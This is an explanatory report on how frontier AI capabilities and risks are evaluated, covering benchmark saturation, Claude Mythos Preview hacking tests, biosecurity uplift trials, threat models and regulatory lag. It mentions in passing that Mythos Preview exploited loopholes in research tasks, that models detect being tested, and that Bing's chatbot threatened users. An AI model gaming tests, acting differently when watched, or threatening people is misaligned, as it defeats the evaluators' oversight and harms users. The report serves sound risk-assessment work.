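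Tests also stop being useful as models improve. A score near 100% proves that a model is very capable, but not how much more it can do. If every new model passes a test, evaluators cannot use that test to argue that a model falls short of a dangerous level. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) argues that frontier developers have nearly reached this point. It estimates that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 could reliably do all but about a dozen of METR's tasks. METR described its expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When it tested an early version of Mythos Preview the next month, it could say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

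Harder benchmarks have also quickly become too easy. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

AISI limits the number of tokens models can use in its hacking tests so that it can still measure their time horizons and compare them over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates these horizons from a set of tasks. Only six of the tasks are eight hours or longer, and the longest is 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI considers low. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that the figures it gets with the limit understate what the models can do.

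### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

The evaluations of Mythos Preview faced most of these difficulties. In AISI's first round of tests, the model was still completing more steps of the network attack as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, so AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. The model failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents a site where computers control physical equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was weak at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

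AISI then tested a newer version of the same model and reports that it finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones". The result on "Cooling Tower" matters more, because even one success proves that the model has the ability. The earlier version may have lacked this ability, since Anthropic had changed the model in the meantime. But anyone who relied on the earlier version's failure would soon have had outdated information.

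McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version's average on "The Last Ones" also levelled off before 100 million tokens, at a high level but still short of all 32 steps. Even more computing might therefore add little on this test.

The existence of two versions of Anthropic's Mythos confused the public discussion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some outside groups had tested the early version, which was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. People who saw little difference between the two companies' models had drawn a fair conclusion from those tests, but the partners were using a different version.

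Anthropic's own tests had mostly become too easy. The company ran 35 of the 40 Cybench challenges ten times each, and Mythos Preview solved all of them every time. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative about frontier models and has turned to searching for flaws in real software instead.

A set of automated AI research tasks had the same problem. Anthropic had used them to show that its models could not yet greatly speed up AI development, because a model that failed the tasks presumably lacked skills it would need to do so. Mythos Preview and the models just before it did so well on the tasks that the results no longer supported that conclusion.

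Anthropic still had to decide whether the model had crossed its threshold for automating research. It concluded that the model had not, mainly because staff who used it every day did not find it close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with the respondents, which it did not do this time.

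An outside test produced contrary evidence on at least one task. An early version of the model rediscovered four of five key ideas from an unpublished machine learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6, even though the testers had time for only a limited number of experiments.

Staff who use a model all day probably notice things that benchmarks miss. But outsiders cannot check their impressions, and the staff work for the company that wants to use the model. Anthropic acknowledged that its judgements rely increasingly on subjective assessments, and it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

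Anthropic also found oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities, and it was not confident that it had found them all. One bug in the research tests had limited models to a working memory of 200,000 tokens, even if they could handle a million. Anthropic fixed the bug and retested Opus 4.6, and its earlier conclusions still held.

Such errors matter most when a score is close to a threshold. On one long virology task, Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as a sign of notable capability. Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and Mythos Preview 0.81. A gap that small could easily come from the test setup, but it puts the two models on opposite sides of the threshold.

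### How tests can overstate danger

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in the real world. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked much of the security software that companies often use. The model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The 97% chance of success in ten attempts also depends on the attacker being able to fail unnoticed and try again. A security team that noticed the first attempt might block the rest.

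The Firefox test was also easier than attacking a fully defended browser, because Anthropic ran the attacks without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps malicious code away from the rest of the computer, and without several other layers of defence. In a harder test by an outside group, an early version of Mythos Preview found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

Scoring rules can inflate results too. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of the model's answers was correct, and in half of the main experiment's runs they told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing repeated answers raised scores by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A user with a real question has nobody to mark the answers, but a hacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, so this scoring rule is more realistic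 for cyberattacks than for exam questions. Models also sometimes cheat, as when Anthropic caught Mythos Preview exploiting loopholes in two of its research tasks and excluded those runs from the scores.

Models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them, which makes it less safe to assume that they will behave the same way in use.

The lack of active defenders in the tests is the most serious of these objections, because it affects the main evidence that Mythos Preview is dangerous. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that cyber evaluations include such defenders, and AISI plans to add monitoring and real-time responses to its simulations. Until results from tests like these are available, nobody can say how much the current tests overstate the threat to a well-protected company.

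Evaluators underestimate what a model can do when they give it weak tools and small budgets, and they overestimate how much damage would follow when they test it on undefended networks. These errors do not cancel out, because a model could easily be more capable than its score suggests and still do less harm to a well-defended target than the test implies.

### What evaluations establish

A successful attack in a test sets a minimum for the protections a developer needs. After its first round of tests, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it access. Tests with better tools or a larger budget could only add to that finding. The finding was also specific enough to act on, and AISI used it to urge organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs.

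Comparisons between models are often more trustworthy than the scores themselves if evaluators use the same tasks and budget. In AISI's first round, Mythos Preview averaged six more steps than Opus 4.6 on the same undefended network, so the lack of defenders cannot explain the difference. To make comparisons more informative, McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets, which indicates what attackers could do with little money and with a lot.

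Developers can also act before they are sure. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons. But its tests had shown that the model could give specific information that might save even experts substantial time, so the company applied its strong safeguards against such use.

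## How capability turns into harm, and how likely the harm is

A model that can break into a company's network usually does no damage until someone uses it against a real company. The harm an ability causes therefore depends on how many people want to misuse it, how many of them try, and how often they succeed.

### Threat models

In its simplest numerical form, a threat model has three factors:

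expected successes per year = number of actors × chance that each one tries × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose 1,000 people could attempt a certain attack, each has a 1% chance of trying in a given year, and 5% of attempts succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.5 a year, or one every two years. If a new model raises the success rate to 10%, the expected number rises to one a year. If each attack would kill 200 people, the model adds 100 expected deaths a year.

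These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones for the most serious threats. The table shows what happens if each factor might be ten times too high or too low.

| Factor | Ten times lower | Best guess | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that each one tries in a year | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of success with the model | 1% | 10% | 100% |
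| Expected successes per year | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of a million, but the realistic range is narrower because the three guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each factor has a 90% chance of lying within the limits in the table, the 90% range for the result runs from about one attack in 54 years to 54 attacks a year. A government would still respond very differently to those two rates.

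Assessors know least about the people who might attempt an attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that successful biological attacks are very rare, and that people who want to carry one out seldom have the expertise and resources. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI will supply the missing expertise. If he is right, the factors in the formula affect each other, because a model that makes an attack easier also increases the number of people who could attempt it, and perhaps the share who think it worth trying.

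Developers can observe some attempts at misuse, but these attempts are hard to interpret. In 2026, Anthropic stopped several attempts by scientists to use its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). Much research of this kind also has peaceful uses, so the number of blocked attempts does not show how many people meant harm. Anthropic also cannot see what people do with other companies' models.

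The same formula works for unintended harm. The assessor replaces the number of actors with the number of times people use the model, then estimates how often the model takes a dangerous action and how often that action does damage.

### What uplift trials have found

Researchers can measure the chance of success more directly than the other two factors. They measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the other tools they have. In a typical trial, researchers give some participants a model and others only the internet, set both groups the same task and compare the results. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so the tasks are exam questions, written plans or harmless laboratory work.

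AI gives novices a large uplift on exam questions and computer-based problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of tasks relevant to biological security, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. With access to several leading models from 2025, participants were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts using the internet on three of the four sets the experts had done. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the participants were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

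In a laboratory, the difference was much smaller. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind, which the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked without guidance, using a harmless stand-in, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

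Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. As Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains, finishing the whole sequence requires success at every task, so there were very few successes to compare. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

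More detailed measures favoured the AI group somewhat. For 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group reached the stage. Pooling the results for all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with both no effect and the doubling in the invented example above, but not with a tenfold increase, at least for novices using mid-2025 models on tasks like these.

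Models had looked much more useful before the trial. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing and watching. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. An attacker held back by poor laboratory skills gains little from better planning. If they have a 90% chance of making a good plan and a 5% chance of carrying it out, perfect planning raises their overall chance of success only from 4.5% to 5%.

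But the models also often gave incorrect advice, as researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found when they read the participants' conversations for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, newer models could raise the success rate even if participants were no more skilled. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio scientists, argues that people should not rely on laboratory inexperience for protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. The trial partly supports this argument. Far more people than expected learned to keep cells alive, including 55% of those without AI, but very few people in either group completed all the core tasks.

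Trials that ask for a written plan fall between these two kinds. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, who had non-experts plan hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group used an ordinary search engine, one used a model from the start, and one planned with the search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. This design let the researchers separate the model's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one. Experts rated each plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which group had written it.

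Some plans written with the model contained instructions as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological attacks. An evaluator who looked only at the quality of the plans, and not at how well people did without the model, would have concluded that the model was dangerous in every field.

Planning trials have found more uplift in newer models, but the two described here used different tasks and scoring, so their results do not measure a trend. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift estimates from different kinds of study. Gupta and colleagues describe a RAND exercise, using models from the summer of 2023, in which access to a model made no significant difference to plans for a biological attack. Último Segundo describes a later Anthropic trial in which people had up to two days to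 write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored higher and made fewer important mistakes than those with only the internet. Anthropic then added protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training.

According to the same work, uplift depends on who receives it. Lone attackers mainly gain information and troubleshooting help, but still lack skill and equipment. An organised group can combine that information with its members' skills and facilities. A state already has experts, so a model may improve its chances by a smaller proportion but lead to more damage in absolute terms. For example, a novice whose chance of success rises from 1% to 2% has doubled it, but an expert who goes from 40% to 50% has gained ten times as many percentage points. The trials above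 tested non-experts, so their results do not show how much a model would help trained attackers.

Trials also take so long that their results describe old models. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, but its results appeared only in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

### Marginal risk

Uplift trials compare people who use a model with people who do not, because only the added harm can be attributed to the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this the marginal risk, the risk beyond what existing technology creates. In the invented example, attackers would succeed 0.5 times a year without the model and once with it, so the marginal risk is 0.5 successful attacks a year. Kapoor and colleagues, who were writing about models whose weights anyone can download, found that much of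 the research on misuse showed that a model could help with something harmful without showing that it helped more than a search engine. They also wanted assessors to count existing defences, such as email filters that block a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it.

Whether a model seems to add risk depends on what it is compared with. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection compares its new model, Beam, with a rival model, Kimi K3. A small group of novices, who did not know which model they were using, wrote plans for a hypothetical biological task. The plans were scored against a list of 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. The results were not statistically significant and included a large outlier. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but a comparison between two models cannot by itself show whether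 either one helps more than the internet does. It can at most show whether releasing Beam would add to the existing risk.

If every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, a large increase in risk can go unnoticed because it happens in small steps. Suppose attackers start with a 5% chance of success, and ten models come out in turn, each raising that chance by a tenth. Every developer can correctly report a small marginal risk, even though the chance of success has risen to 13% by the tenth model. To catch this, assessors also need to compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had before any of the models existed.

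Measuring marginal risk also does not show whether the total risk is acceptable. An aircraft that is no more dangerous than its competitors still has to meet the risk limit for aviation.

### What attackers have done so far

Cybersecurity provides a partial check on these predictions, because attacks are common and defenders can study them. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools to assist their operations. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new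 in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

People who predicted that AI would increase cyberattacks were right, but the attacks the agency described look different from those that get the most attention in tests of frontier models, such as finding unknown flaws in a browser or taking over a network in 32 steps. AI seems to have mainly increased the number of attempts, which can matter as much as making attacks better. If AI leaves the success rate in the earlier example at 5% but makes people five times as likely to try, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.5 to 2.5 a year. An uplift trial would not measure this increase, because everyone in a trial attempts the task.

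A developer can secure its own model and still misjudge the threat. No company's filters reach attackers who use open models, and resold access makes it harder for a company to know who its users are.

The evidence from real attacks is limited because defenders see only the attacks they detect, and it is often hard to tell whether a hacker used AI. The most serious predictions concern rarer events, such as a long power grid failure, and a few months of ordinary attacks provide little information about how likely those are.

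### The missing base rate

An insurer estimates how likely a house is to burn down by starting from a base rate, which is how often the event has happened in comparable cases. The most feared harms from frontier AI have no past cases to count. Transformer notes that nobody has yet carried out a biological attack with the help of AI, which is one reason well-informed people still disagree about how worried to be.

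It is tempting to treat a clean record as proof of safety, but a simple calculation shows how little it proves. The formula for repeated attempts, (1 − p)^n, also gives the highest failure rate p that would still leave a 5% chance of n tests without a failure. It is about:

3/n

Suppose a developer tests 10,000 requests and its model never gives dangerous help. The statistical rule of three then puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 100 million times, a failure rate at that bound would produce about 30,000 failures. The developer would need 300 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one expected failure in 100 million uses.

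The rule applies to years as well as tests. If three years pass without a certain kind of attack, the 95% upper bound on its frequency is one attack a year. Even this bound assumes that the three years were alike, but the models available in the third year may be far more capable than those in the first.

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are a random sample of what will happen in use. Attackers deliberately break this assumption. If one wording in a million gets past a model's safeguards, ordinary users will rarely come across it, but attackers can have a program try millions of wordings. They can then reuse and share any that work. For anyone who uses one, the failure rate may be close to 100%, whatever the developer measured beforehand.

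Tests may be unrepresentative even without an attacker. If the 10,000 requests are slight variations on 100 basic ones, they may provide little more information than 100 separate tests, for which the bound is 3%. Evaluators' requests may also differ from what users ask, and the model may behave better when it detects a test. In each case, the true failure rate can be higher than the calculated bound.

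### Estimating risk without a track record

Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate risk despite the lack of past cases. One is to learn more from tests that a model passes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates, for each request, the probability that the model would give a harmful answer if someone asked repeatedly. An ordinary test can't distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer from a one-in-a-trillion chance, since the model will almost certainly pass in both cases. The study found that the highest probabilities in a sample of requests rise in a regular way as the sample grows, so the researchers could extend the pattern to forecast the worst case among many more requests than they had tested.

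The forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as in the tests. Going from 10,000 tests to 100 million uses is a 10,000-fold increase, which is ten times larger. The method requires future requests to resemble the tested ones, so it does not account for attackers who search for weaknesses. Researchers also have to know which harmful behaviour to look for.

Another approach borrows probabilistic risk assessment from nuclear power and spaceflight. Engineers in those fields map the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, such as damage to a reactor's core, and estimate the probability of each. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that the method does not carry over directly, because engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can divide a power station into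 pumps and valves. A network's behaviour also changes when a developer trains it further, and it may fail in ways that engineers did not map.

In the adapted version, assessors trace how each of a model's capabilities, areas of knowledge and means of acting on the world could harm society. Where no failure data exist, they assign each risk to a broad band of likelihood, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100", and a broad band of severity. They record their evidence and assumptions so that other people can see which assumptions they disagree with. The bands are still a matter of judgement, though, and the uncertainty grows as assessors combine them. If they multiply three estimates, each in a tenfold band, the result may lie anywhere in a thousandfold range.

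This kind of assessment still depends on someone having thought of the danger. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) focuses on that problem and takes its model from terrorism insurance. The US government requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One exercise described a car bomb with radioactive material at a particular street corner in Atlanta, including the time of day and the wind. Insurers had to estimate the damage to property, the cost of interrupted business and the claims from injured workers.

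Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this regularly for AI. One team would write detailed scenarios of catastrophes, and a separate team of insurance underwriters, who assess risks for a living, would estimate how likely and how costly each one is. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would then repeat the process. The total loss up to time t is:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

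N(t) is the number of events that have occurred by time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If underwriters think an event has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and would cost $40 billion, the expected loss is $200 million a year. Each new scenario turns an event nobody had imagined into one that somebody has at least tried to estimate. Writing scenarios can also reduce exaggerated fears, because a detailed story shows how many things would have to go wrong.

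The underwriters' figures are the weak point. When underwriters price the risk of a bomb in Atlanta, they know how explosives behave and what the buildings are worth, but they have no comparable knowledge about an AI system that helps someone design a new weapon. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot remove the deepest uncertainty, since no team will think of everything.

Both methods rely on expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for probabilities when data are lacking. Assessors usually question the experts separately, ask for a range as well as a best guess, and combine the answers. The Active Site trial offers a rare check on such estimates. Before the results were known, specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) forecast that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. The actual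 figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. The forecasters overestimated both groups' success and expected a large benefit from AI that did not appear.

This was one trial of an unusually hard task, and it does not show that experts always exaggerate. The forecasters discussed in connection with Anthropic's faster progress instead expected too little. Forecasters can learn from the trial's result, but people who estimate the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years may never find out how good their estimate was. Assessors therefore cannot easily tell which experts to trust.

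A safety case brings different kinds of evidence together in one argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts: a safety objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for each claim, and the conditions under which the argument holds. The developer has to convince a reviewer who starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. In the paper's example, the risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer argues that the model lacks the abilities to cause such an event, even after a year of improvements in tools and prompting. After that year, the developer has to write a new safety case.

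By the rule of three, a clean record alone would need to cover 30 million years without such an event to support the risk figure in the example. A developer therefore has to rely on capability tests, but nobody has a good method for justifying the step from "the model failed these tasks" to "the risk is below 1 in 10 million". Critics in other industries say that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. The main benefit of safety cases may be that a reviewer can find the weakest claim and challenge it.

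### What developers publish

Developers often describe the level of risk in words rather than numbers. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", given its safeguards. For new types of weapon, it expects the risk to remain "low (with substantial uncertainty)" even if it released the model to everyone.

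Readers can interpret a phrase like "very low" very differently. One might take it to mean a 1 in 1,000 chance per year and another 1 in 10 million. For an event that would kill a million people, the first reading implies 1,000 expected deaths a year and the second 0.1. A regulator cannot compare the phrase with a numerical limit like those in aviation or nuclear power. Nobody can tell whether two companies that both write "low" mean the same thing, or check afterwards whether the rating was accurate.

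Developers can reasonably object that a single number would look far more precise than the evidence allows, but they could publish a range instead. A range such as "between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 1,000 a year" would show how little the company knows, and would still let a government ask whether the upper end is acceptable. Verbal ratings are also more informative when they include a comparison. Anthropic rates the risk that Mythos Preview will itself act against its developer's intentions as "very low, but higher than for previous models", so readers at least learn that this risk is increasing.

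## How speed and generality set frontier AI apart from other regulated technologies

Regulators have often had to judge products that nobody fully understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. Risks that are hard to quantify therefore don't by themselves make frontier AI a special case, and some scholars think governments should treat it much like earlier technologies.

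### Frontier AI and five other technologies

The table compares frontier AI with five technologies that governments regulate or oversee to some degree. The entries describe typical cases, and all have exceptions.

| Technology | Intended use | Stability of design | Past failures to learn from | Time between major versions | Ease of copying | Who holds the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
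| Medicines | One condition, at set doses | Fixed | Trials and reports of side effects | Often ten years or more | Needs a laboratory or factory | The maker, which must share trial data with the regulator |
| Aircraft | Flight within set limits | Fixed unless the regulator approves a change | A century of accident reports | Years to decades | Very hard | Makers, airlines, regulators and accident investigators |
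| Nuclear reactors | Producing power | Fixed unless the regulator approves a change | Few major accidents, many records of failed parts | Decades | Very hard | Makers, operators and regulators |
| Risky biological research | Answering one scientific question | Organisms can mutate | Few known accidents, patchy records | Weeks to months between experiments | Organisms reproduce, and methods spread through publications | The researchers and often their readers |
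| Ordinary software | A list of functions | Changes often, but people decide on each change | Many recorded faults and break-ins | Weeks to years | Almost free | The developer, or everyone if the code is public |
| Frontier AI | Almost any task on a computer | Changes with training, tools and instructions | A few years of incidents, no catastrophes | Weeks to months | Almost free once someone has the weights | A few companies, which only partly understand their models |

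Assessing a product that contains AI is manageable when its intended use is specified. The makers of a self-driving car, for example, can specify the roads, speed limits and weather it has to cope with. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call safety work on a specific application "downstream". Work on frontier models is typically "upstream", meaning it covers dangers outside any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. A bank that uses a model to sort customers' emails can assess that use in the ordinary way, but the model's developer cannot do this for every use because it does not know them all in advance.

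New versions also arrive quickly. Anthropic alone released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in April, Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September. A single large drug trial can take longer than the time between the first and last of these releases.

None of the features in the bottom row is new. Electricity and computers also have many uses, ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy, and biologists sometimes create organisms whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. Aviation once had few accident records too. The news outlet Semafor compares frontier AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and research. It adds that, for anyone who believes AI could escape human control, AI is the first technology too dangerous to learn about in this way. Experts dispute that belief, but the comparison with early aviation is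 reassuring only if early AI accidents are small.

The combination of features is new, and it matters because in each older technology, one feature limits the harm another can cause. If a medicine has an unexpected side effect, the regulator can withdraw it. Inspectors can visit the laboratory where a dangerous virus experiment takes place. Software spreads instantly, but a payroll program does not unexpectedly develop an ability in chemistry. A frontier model has none of these limits once its weights are public.

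In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) compare AI with nuclear weapons. They point out that even with treaties, inspections and decades of diplomacy, controlling the spread of nuclear weapons was feasible only because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent for AI, whose basic techniques are widely known. Advanced chips come closest, but a chip shortage limits who can train a leading model much more than who can run a copy of one.

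### How far rules fall behind

Models keep improving while governments write rules for them. If capability doubles every d months and a rule takes T months to come into force, capability grows in the meantime by a factor of:

2^(T/d)

If a quantity doubles every 6 months, it grows by a factor of eight (2^3) during the 18 months a rule takes, or by a factor of 64 if the rule takes 36 months.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time d, which is uncertain. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated the doubling time for hacking tasks at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Over 18 months, the first estimate gives almost fivefold growth and the second fourteenfold. These figures describe the length of the tasks that models can complete, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily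 twice as dangerous. The lag also does less harm to a law that requires developers to use the best available tests than to one that lists particular tests, which may be out of date before it takes effect.

The events around Mythos Preview show how long a fast response takes.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Weeks since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic makes an early version widely available to its staff | 0 |
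| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and gives selected partners access | 6 |
| June 2 | The US president issues an executive order on advanced AI | 14 |
| Early August | The White House has a framework for testing models' cybersecurity risks | About 23 |

At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, the length of hacking tasks that leading models can complete would have slightly more than doubled over the 23 weeks. That lag is small compared with the 18-month example, but legislation usually takes longer than the route the White House took, which was an executive order and a framework whose details it does not plan to publish, Semafor reports.

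Anthropic announced the model after about a quarter of the time had passed. Until then, the public depended on precautions the company had chosen for itself. Anthropic held its 24-hour review before wide internal use to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. It also notes that its safety framework did not require it to withhold the model from general release.

### How soon open models catch up

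Withholding a model limits access to its capabilities only until someone publishes an equally capable one. In July 2026, AISI reported that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking when AISI ran its tests, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2 came out in June, four months after Opus 4.6 and seven months after Opus 4.5. Earlier open models had trailed by six to ten months in AISI's internal tests.

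Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* does not show the same narrowing. It puts the average lag in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For hacking, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, at the upper end of AISI's range. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) describes AISI's result fairly, but it is unclear from AISI's and Epoch AI's figures together whether open models are catching up or staying about as far behind.

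If the delay is four to seven months from April 7, an open model should match Mythos Preview's hacking skills between early August and early November 2026. The US testing framework appeared at the start of that period, and a law that took 18 months would have arrived about a year too late. Threat Beat's *Closing the Frontier AI Gap* similarly estimates that defenders have three to five months to strengthen their systems before foreign adversaries use comparable abilities on a large scale.

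Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, so a government that wants to restrict a dangerous ability has to act before an open model acquires it. Closed models, whose weights are kept private, can also be misused. Semafor cites a report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI to plan attacks, and that most of the models they use are closed.

### Acting on thin evidence

Because of this lag, governments that act early, on thin evidence, may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait for better evidence may act only after serious harm has occurred. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", as Xavier (2026) explains in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*.

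David Collingridge described an older version of the problem in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they understand the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that could be corrected cheaply later. His dilemma fits frontier AI well, except that he described society losing control gradually, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of that model in a day.

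#### The case for waiting

Many people want strong evidence before governments restrict AI. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue against this view in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and collect examples of it. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". That year, 17 researchers argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

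Early rules can also lock bad categories into law. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025, Knight First Amendment Institute) gives the example of a law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk", which would treat a program that decides claims the same as one that only converts scanned pages into text. A law that recognises only "automated" and "non-automated" decisions would discourage companies from trying new kinds of human oversight that fall between the two.

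Thresholds for training compute may already be such a mistake. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor complained that policymakers had settled on 10^26 calculations "rather arbitrarily". Xavier concludes that a rule based only on the scale of training is probably incomplete, because post-training and longer computing time also make models more capable.

#### The case for acting

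Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, because some harms are easier to measure than others and companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, so other developers could not learn from the incident.

Casper and colleagues also warn against trusting a clean safety record. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986. By the formula for repeated attempts, nine successes rule out with 95% confidence only failure rates above 28% per flight.

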